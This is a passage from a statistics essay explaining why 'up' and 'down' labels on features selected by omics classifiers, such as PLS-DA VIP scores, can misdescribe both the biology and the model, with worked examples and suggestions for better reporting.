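| 1 | 4% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

In a study with 20 patients per class, if the classifier chose 50 genes for reasons unrelated to their mean differences and each had a true difference of 0.2, about 13 of the labels would be wrong, and the table would not show which ones.

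Labelling only the significant differences helps, but the benefit is limited in very small studies. With six animals per group and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, roughly 18% of the differences that reach p < 0.05 have the wrong sign. Those with the right sign greatly exaggerate the true difference, because a difference must be at least 1.3 sample standard deviations to be significant with groups this small.

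### Mixtures, batches and relative abundances

A larger study reduces random error but not the errors that come from what the laboratory measured. Tissue and blood samples are mixtures of cells, and a disease can change the mixture. Suppose a gene has an expression level of 10 in neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and 2 in all other blood cells. Neutrophils make up 60% of the cells in healthy people and 75% in patients. Suppose also that the disease lowers the gene's expression by 5% in every type of cell. The average in healthy blood is

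$$0.60\times10+0.40\times2=6.8,$$

and in patients it is

$$0.75\times9.5+0.25\times1.9=7.6.$$

The gene gets the label "up", although its expression fell in every cell type. The label correctly describes the blood sample, but many papers use the word "upregulated", which suggests that cells increased the gene's activity.

Batches cause a similar error. Suppose one laboratory processed samples from 15 of the 20 sick patients and 5 of the 20 healthy ones, and its instrument reads half a standard deviation too high. This adds 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25 standard deviations to the mean difference. A gene that is actually 0.1 lower in sick patients will, on average, appear 0.15 higher. With 1,000 patients per class in the same proportions, this difference in the wrong direction would usually be highly significant.

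A difference in urine dilution can shift nearly every metabolite at once. A tutorial for MetaboAnalyst, a web tool for metabolomics, uses 77 urine samples from cancer patients, some of whom had cachexia, a severe loss of weight and muscle. Of the 63 metabolites, 61 had a higher mean in the patients with cachexia. One of them was creatinine, a waste product of muscle that doctors often use to correct for dilution, and its mean was about 1.9 times as high. Relative to that increase, 24 of the other 62 metabolites were down, including 22 that had been "up". But creatinine isn't a neutral reference, since cachexia affects muscle, so neither set of labels is clearly right.

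Microbiome data have this problem by design, because sequencing usually gives each microbe's share of the total and not its amount. In the following example, the only change is that microbe A doubles:

| | Amount before | Amount after | Share before | Share after | Label from shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbe A | 60 | 120 | 60% | 75% | up |
| Microbe B | 30 | 30 | 30% | 19% | down |
| Microbe C | 10 | 10 | 10% | 6% | down |

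Even if microbe B had grown by 20%, its share would have fallen to 22%. The ratio of B to C is 3 before and after, so ratios between microbes are safe to compare. To tell whether a particular microbe grew, a laboratory also has to measure the total amount.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of L-citrulline supplementation in the basal diet on reproductive performance*, added an amino acid to cows' feed and compared their gut bacteria with those of untreated cows. The phylum Firmicutes had its largest share, 66%, in the higher-dose group, while Bacteroidota had its largest share, 31%, in the untreated group. They interpret the higher share of Firmicutes as an increase and link it to better carbohydrate digestion. But the same shares could arise if the amount of Firmicutes stayed constant and the amount of Bacteroidota fell.

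Preprocessing can introduce the problem into other omics data. A report that MetaboAnalyst (2022) generated for one user shows that the software rescaled every sample to the same total before comparing the groups. If one abundant metabolite rises, this step lowers the values of all the others.

### VIP scores

Metabolomics has its own version of the labelled ranking. Gromski, Muhamadali and colleagues, in *A tutorial review*, call partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) the best-known classification method in the field. PLS-DA compresses the features into a few weighted sums, called components, and predicts the class from those:

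1. Find the weights, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum of the features has the largest covariance with the class.
2. Remove from the data everything that this component explains.
3. Repeat on what is left to get the next component.
4. Predict the class from the components by linear regression.

The usual importance score is VIP, short for variable importance in projection. It averages a feature's squared weights over the components, counting each component by how much it helps to predict the class. *Breath analysis by ultra-sensitive broadband laser spectroscopy detects SARS-CoV-2 infection* and *Robust Wavelength Selection Using Filter-Wrapper Method and Input Scaling* both give versions of the formula

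$$\mathrm{VIP}_j^2=p\,\frac{\sum_a S_a\,w_{ja}^2}{\sum_a S_a},\qquad \sum_j w_{ja}^2=1,$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $w_{ja}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in component $a$, and $S_a$ is the variance of the class that component $a$ explains. The squares discard the signs of the weights, just as absolute values do.

Most researchers keep the features with a VIP above 1. But adding up the formula over all features gives

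$$\sum_j\mathrm{VIP}_j^2=p\,\frac{\sum_a S_a\sum_j w_{ja}^2}{\sum_a S_a}=p.$$

The squared VIPs therefore average exactly 1 in every dataset, as *Breath analysis by ultra-sensitive broadband laser spectroscopy detects SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2022) also notes. A cut-off of 1 selects the features whose squared VIP is above average, so it always selects some features unless all the VIPs are equal.

Many features can have a VIP above 1 even when none is related to the class. If the features are also independent, the weights in a component are roughly normally distributed. About 32% of the features then pass this cut-off in a model with one component, and about 37% in a model with two equally important components.

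*Seminal Plasma Metabolomic Responses to Selenium Supplementation and Testicular Heat Stress* (Lekola, Nkomo and Lehloenya, 2026) used the cut-off to select 239 of 536 metabolites, or 45%. The study had 20 rams in four groups, which received selenium, heat stress, both or neither. The VIPs had a mean of 0.927 and a standard deviation of 0.376, and 0.927² + 0.376² = 1.00, as the formula requires. The paper reports that 64% of the metabolites accounted for nearly 80% of the total VIP, and concludes that the information was concentrated in a relatively limited subset. By the same calculation as above, pure noise would need only about 50% of the features to reach 80% with one component, and about 61% with two. The rams' metabolites may not have been noise, but neither figure is evidence of that.

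One label per feature can be too few, as the ram study also shows. The metabolite with the highest VIP, listed only as Var462, fell to about 28% of its control level when the rams received selenium without heat stress. Under heat stress, selenium raised it by about 62%. A feature has a single VIP for all four groups, but "up" or "down" makes sense only when the groups being compared are named.

### One component or several

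Whether a label can contradict a PLS-DA model depends on the number of components. Boulesteix (2004), in *PLS dimension reduction for classification of microarray data*, defines the first component by the same maximum-covariance rule as above. The solution is to make each weight proportional to the feature's own covariance with the class, which also follows from the matrix formula in Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?* If $y_i$ is 1 for the $n_+$ sick patients and 0 for the $n_-$ healthy ones, then

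$$w_{j1}\;\propto\;\sum_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)(y_i-\bar y)=\frac{n_+n_-}{n}\,(\bar x_j^+-\bar x_j^-).$$

In a model with one component, the weight therefore always has the same sign as the mean difference, however strongly the features are correlated.

The agreement comes at a price, because such a ranking contains nothing new. With standardised features, the first weight is proportional to the correlation $r_j$ between the feature and the class. For two classes, the t-statistic depends only on this correlation and the number of samples:

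$$t_j^2=(n-2)\,\frac{r_j^2}{1-r_j^2}.$$

VIP and the t-test then rank the features in the same order. Boulesteix proved a similar result in a doctoral thesis, showing that selecting genes by the first component is equivalent to a common method of scoring them one at a time.

Components after the first correct for correlations between features, so a feature's weight can then differ in sign from its difference in means. Brereton and Lloyd (2014), in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis*, show that with two classes of equal size, a one-component model assigns each sample to the class with the nearer mean, while a model with all its components is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis. Adding components thus moves the model from mean differences towards weights that are conditional on the other features.

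The two genes with a within-class correlation of 0.8 illustrate this. The table also includes a third gene, unrelated to the class and to the other two. The coefficients are for standardised genes and equal-sized classes.

| | Mean difference | Coefficient, one component | Coefficient, two components | VIP, one component | VIP, two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
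| Gene 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.33 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gene 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model with two components, gene 2 passes the cut-off and gets the label "up", although its coefficient is negative. In the model with one component, the label is right, but the gene doesn't pass.

Gene 3 also matters here, despite its VIP of 0. Without it, $p$ would be 2 instead of 3, and gene 2's VIP in the two-component model would be 0.91, below the cut-off, although the predictions would be the same. Adding useless metabolites to a dataset can therefore push others over the cut-off.

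### Two animal studies

Li and colleagues also measured metabolites in the cows' blood, with six cows per group. They used orthogonal PLS-DA, a variant of PLS-DA that puts variation unrelated to the class into separate components. They selected the 345 metabolites with a VIP above 1 and a p-value below 0.05, and called 186 of them up-regulated and 159 down-regulated.

VIP and the t-test give the same ranking in a one-component model, as shown above, so when both criteria are applied, only the stricter threshold has any effect. In pure noise with two groups of six, a VIP of 1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.34, so with a p-value cutoff of 0.05, only the p-value threshold would affect the selection. That cutoff lets through one in 20 unaffected metabolites unless the analyst corrects for multiple testing. Neither threshold depends on the sign of a coefficient, so the 186 and 159 describe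 the group means and not the model.

*Maternal Vitamin D Deficiency During Pregnancy Alters Hepatic Metabolism* (Isogai, Imai and colleagues, 2026) compared the livers of two groups of six mice, one of them born to mothers that lacked vitamin D. Of 113 compounds, 45 had a VIP of at least 1, but only two, proline and 4-aminobutyric acid, passed the study's stricter test for individual changes, which required at least a twofold difference and a false discovery rate below 10%. Both were higher in the vitamin D group's offspring.

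The paper nevertheless describes several others as increased or reduced, including four purine compounds with lower levels. Purine metabolism was significant in a separate pathway test after correction (a false discovery rate of 3.6%), which is some evidence that the group changed. It is weaker evidence for the direction of each compound's change, and the purines didn't all change in the same direction, since allantoin was higher.

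### How software shows direction

Many readers see VIP scores in a standard plot from MetaboAnalyst. Dots show the VIP of the top 15 metabolites, and each dot has a row of coloured boxes beside it, one per group, on a scale from "Low" to "High". According to the caption in the 2022 analysis report, the boxes indicate the metabolite's relative concentration in each group, so they don't show anything about the model.

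The coloured boxes may not show much about the concentrations either. *Plot PLS important features*, the code for this plot in a 2019 package derived from MetaboAnalyst, calculates each group's mean, ranks the groups and chooses the colours by rank. With two groups, the one with the higher mean always gets the colour for "High" and the other gets the colour for "Low", so a difference of 0.01 standard deviations looks the same as a difference of 3. If the web version works the same way, the boxes show only which group has the higher mean, not how large or certain the difference is.

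The plot is easy to misread. Ferrasi, Lima and colleagues (2023) used one to compare patients with chronic hepatitis C and healthy people. They write in the legend that red marks the most relevant biomarkers and that relevance declines towards green, but also that "Red = up-regulation; Green = down-regulation". The colours can't show both, because a metabolite that is much lower in patients may be highly relevant, which would make it red under the first definition and green under the second.

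omicverse, a Python package for omics data, has the reverse problem. It colours the VIP bars by the sign of the PLS-DA coefficient, which does describe the model, but its documentation calls the colours "upregulated" and "downregulated". For gene 2 in the table above, the two-component model would produce a blue bar for "downregulated", although the gene's mean is higher in the sick patients.

Sometimes the label and the score come from different versions of the data. MetaboAnalyst's tutorial calculates the fold change (the ratio of the two group means) before taking logarithms and fits PLS-DA afterwards. Suppose a metabolite has the values 1, 1 and 16 in three patients and 4, 4 and 4 in three controls. The means are 6 and 4, so the fold change is 1.5 and the label is "up". The means of the base-2 logarithms are 1.33 and 2, so the metabolite's weight in the first component is negative, and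 the label and weight disagree even with one component. Lekola and colleagues likewise ran their t-tests on the raw data and their multivariate models on logarithms.

Both averages are valid summaries. The raw mean depends heavily on the one patient with a value of 16, while the mean of the logarithms reflects the other two. A results table should state which scale the label comes from, preferably the one the model was trained on.

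### Signed scores in enrichment analysis

Some analysts combine the two columns into one number before looking for pathways. They multiply each gene's importance $I_j$ by the sign of its mean difference:

$$\text{signed score}_j=I_j\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\bar x_j^+-\bar x_j^-).$$

Researchers then rank all the genes from the most positive score to the most negative. Gene set enrichment analysis tests whether a pathway's genes cluster near either end of this list. The result seems to show which pathways are more or less active in the disease.

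Multiplying each importance score by the sign of the difference in means gives the least certain signs as much influence as the most certain. Suppose the most important of 20,000 genes has almost no difference in means, perhaps because its effect is U-shaped. It ranks first if its mean is 0.01 standard deviations higher in sick patients, and last if its mean is 0.01 lower. Ranking by the t-statistic avoids this problem, because a gene with a tiny difference stays in the middle either way.

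If a pathway's important genes act through interactions, half of them may get positive labels and half negative ones by chance. Their average score is then near zero, although the classifier relies on all of them.

The opposite error occurs when the genes are correlated, because chance then tends to move their means in the same direction. In a pathway of ten genes with no true mean differences, the probability that all ten get the same label is 0.2% if the genes are independent, but about 46% if every pair has a correlation of 0.8. With all ten labels the same, the pathway would be at one end of the list, and a test that treats the genes as independent would show strong enrichment.

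Li and colleagues' pathway results also depend on these labels. Each pathway's score runs from −1, if all its metabolites are down, to 1, if all are up. Arginine biosynthesis, the pathway the supplement was meant to supply, tended to be up at the lower dose and down at the higher one. The abstract reports upregulation in the experimental groups without distinguishing between the doses. The difference between doses may be real, but with six cows per group and a few metabolites per pathway, chance could also reverse the sign. Three independent metabolites that the supplement doesn't affect would all get the same label a quarter of the time.

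A signed ranking is sound if the sign and the size come from the same quantity. The t-statistic is suited to finding which pathways differ between the classes, and the signed coefficient of a linear model to finding how the model uses them. For a nonlinear model, the unsigned importance is usually the better choice. Fang and colleagues' scores for gene pairs also follow this rule. One score is the correlation in one class minus the correlation in the other, so a positive score means the correlation is higher in the first class, regardless of the class means. They convert the scores to p-values by shuffling the class labels, and treat positive and negative scores separately.

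### When the label is harmless

The "up" or "down" label causes few problems in a linear model if the features are nearly uncorrelated and the mean differences are large compared with their standard errors. When the features are nearly uncorrelated, the label matches the sign of the weight. It also matches in a one-component PLS-DA model, provided that the label and the model use the same scale.

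An analyst with a linear model can check whether each coefficient has the same sign as the difference in means. If the signs agree for all 50 genes in a table, the labels don't misdescribe the model, but they still don't show whether the disease changed the expression of those genes within cells or only changed the mixture of cells.

### Better ways to report direction

The mean difference is worth reporting as a separate finding, with a confidence interval. With 20 patients per class, the 95% interval is about ±0.64 standard deviations. An observed difference of 0.2 standard deviations becomes "0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8)", which shows that the direction is unknown. "Higher in patients" is a better description than "upregulated", which implies that the cells increased expression.

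These intervals are too optimistic if the analyst selected the genes using the same patients. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues assigned random labels to random points and found that PLS-DA separated the two classes perfectly once there were at least twice as many features as samples, while its cross-validated error stayed near 50%. The top features in such data differ visibly between the groups because the method selected them for that difference. Calculating the mean differences in patients who weren't used to select the genes avoids this bias.

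The direction of the model's response belongs in a separate column. For a linear model, the sign of the coefficient is enough. For any other model, an analyst can draw an effect curve:

1. Choose a range of values for the gene that occur in the data.
2. Set the gene to one of these values in every patient and leave the other genes alone.
3. Average the model's scores over the patients.
4. Repeat for each value and plot the averages.

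A rising curve means that higher values raise the predicted risk, and a U-shaped effect appears as a U. Interactions can cancel out in the average, so it helps to draw a line for each patient as well. If half the lines rise and half fall, the gene has no single direction. When genes are strongly correlated, the gene's value should be varied only near each patient's own value. Otherwise the curve depends on impossible samples, as in ordinary shuffling.

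Signed attributions, such as SHAP values, give similar information when plotted against the gene's value, though not when averaged over patients.

The table shows the two directions separately for three genes that would all be labelled "up". The intervals are based on an assumed 20 patients per class.

| Gene | Difference in means (95% interval) | Model's score as the gene rises |
|---|---|---|
| Strong marker | 1.1 (0.5 to 1.7) | rises |
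| Gene correlated with a better marker | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) | falls |
| Hormone with a U-shaped effect | 0.1 (−0.5 to 0.7) | falls, then rises |

Another option is to take the direction from the classifier itself. Clark, Hu and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristic Direction Approach to Identify Differentially Expressed Genes*, fit a linear classifier to the logarithms of gene expression and use the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. They scale this vector to length 1, so that

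$$\sum_j b_j^2=1,$$

and interpret $b_j^2$ as gene $j$'s share of the total difference between the classes. The sign of $b_j$ gives the direction. In one of their illustrations, two genes separate the classes well together, though neither would pass a t-test. They tested the method on experiments that switched a transcription factor (a protein that controls other genes) off or raised its level, and report that it found the factor's known targets better than the t-test did. This supports the ranking by $b_j^2$ more than the interpretation of the signs.

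The method guarantees that size and sign describe the same model, but it doesn't remove suppressors. For the two genes with a correlation of 0.8 and mean differences of 1 and 0.5, the vector is (0.89, −0.45), so gene 2 gets 20% of the total and a negative sign, although its mean is higher in the sick patients. When gene 2 has no mean difference, its share rises to 39%. Readers would still need the mean differences to know how the disease changes each gene.
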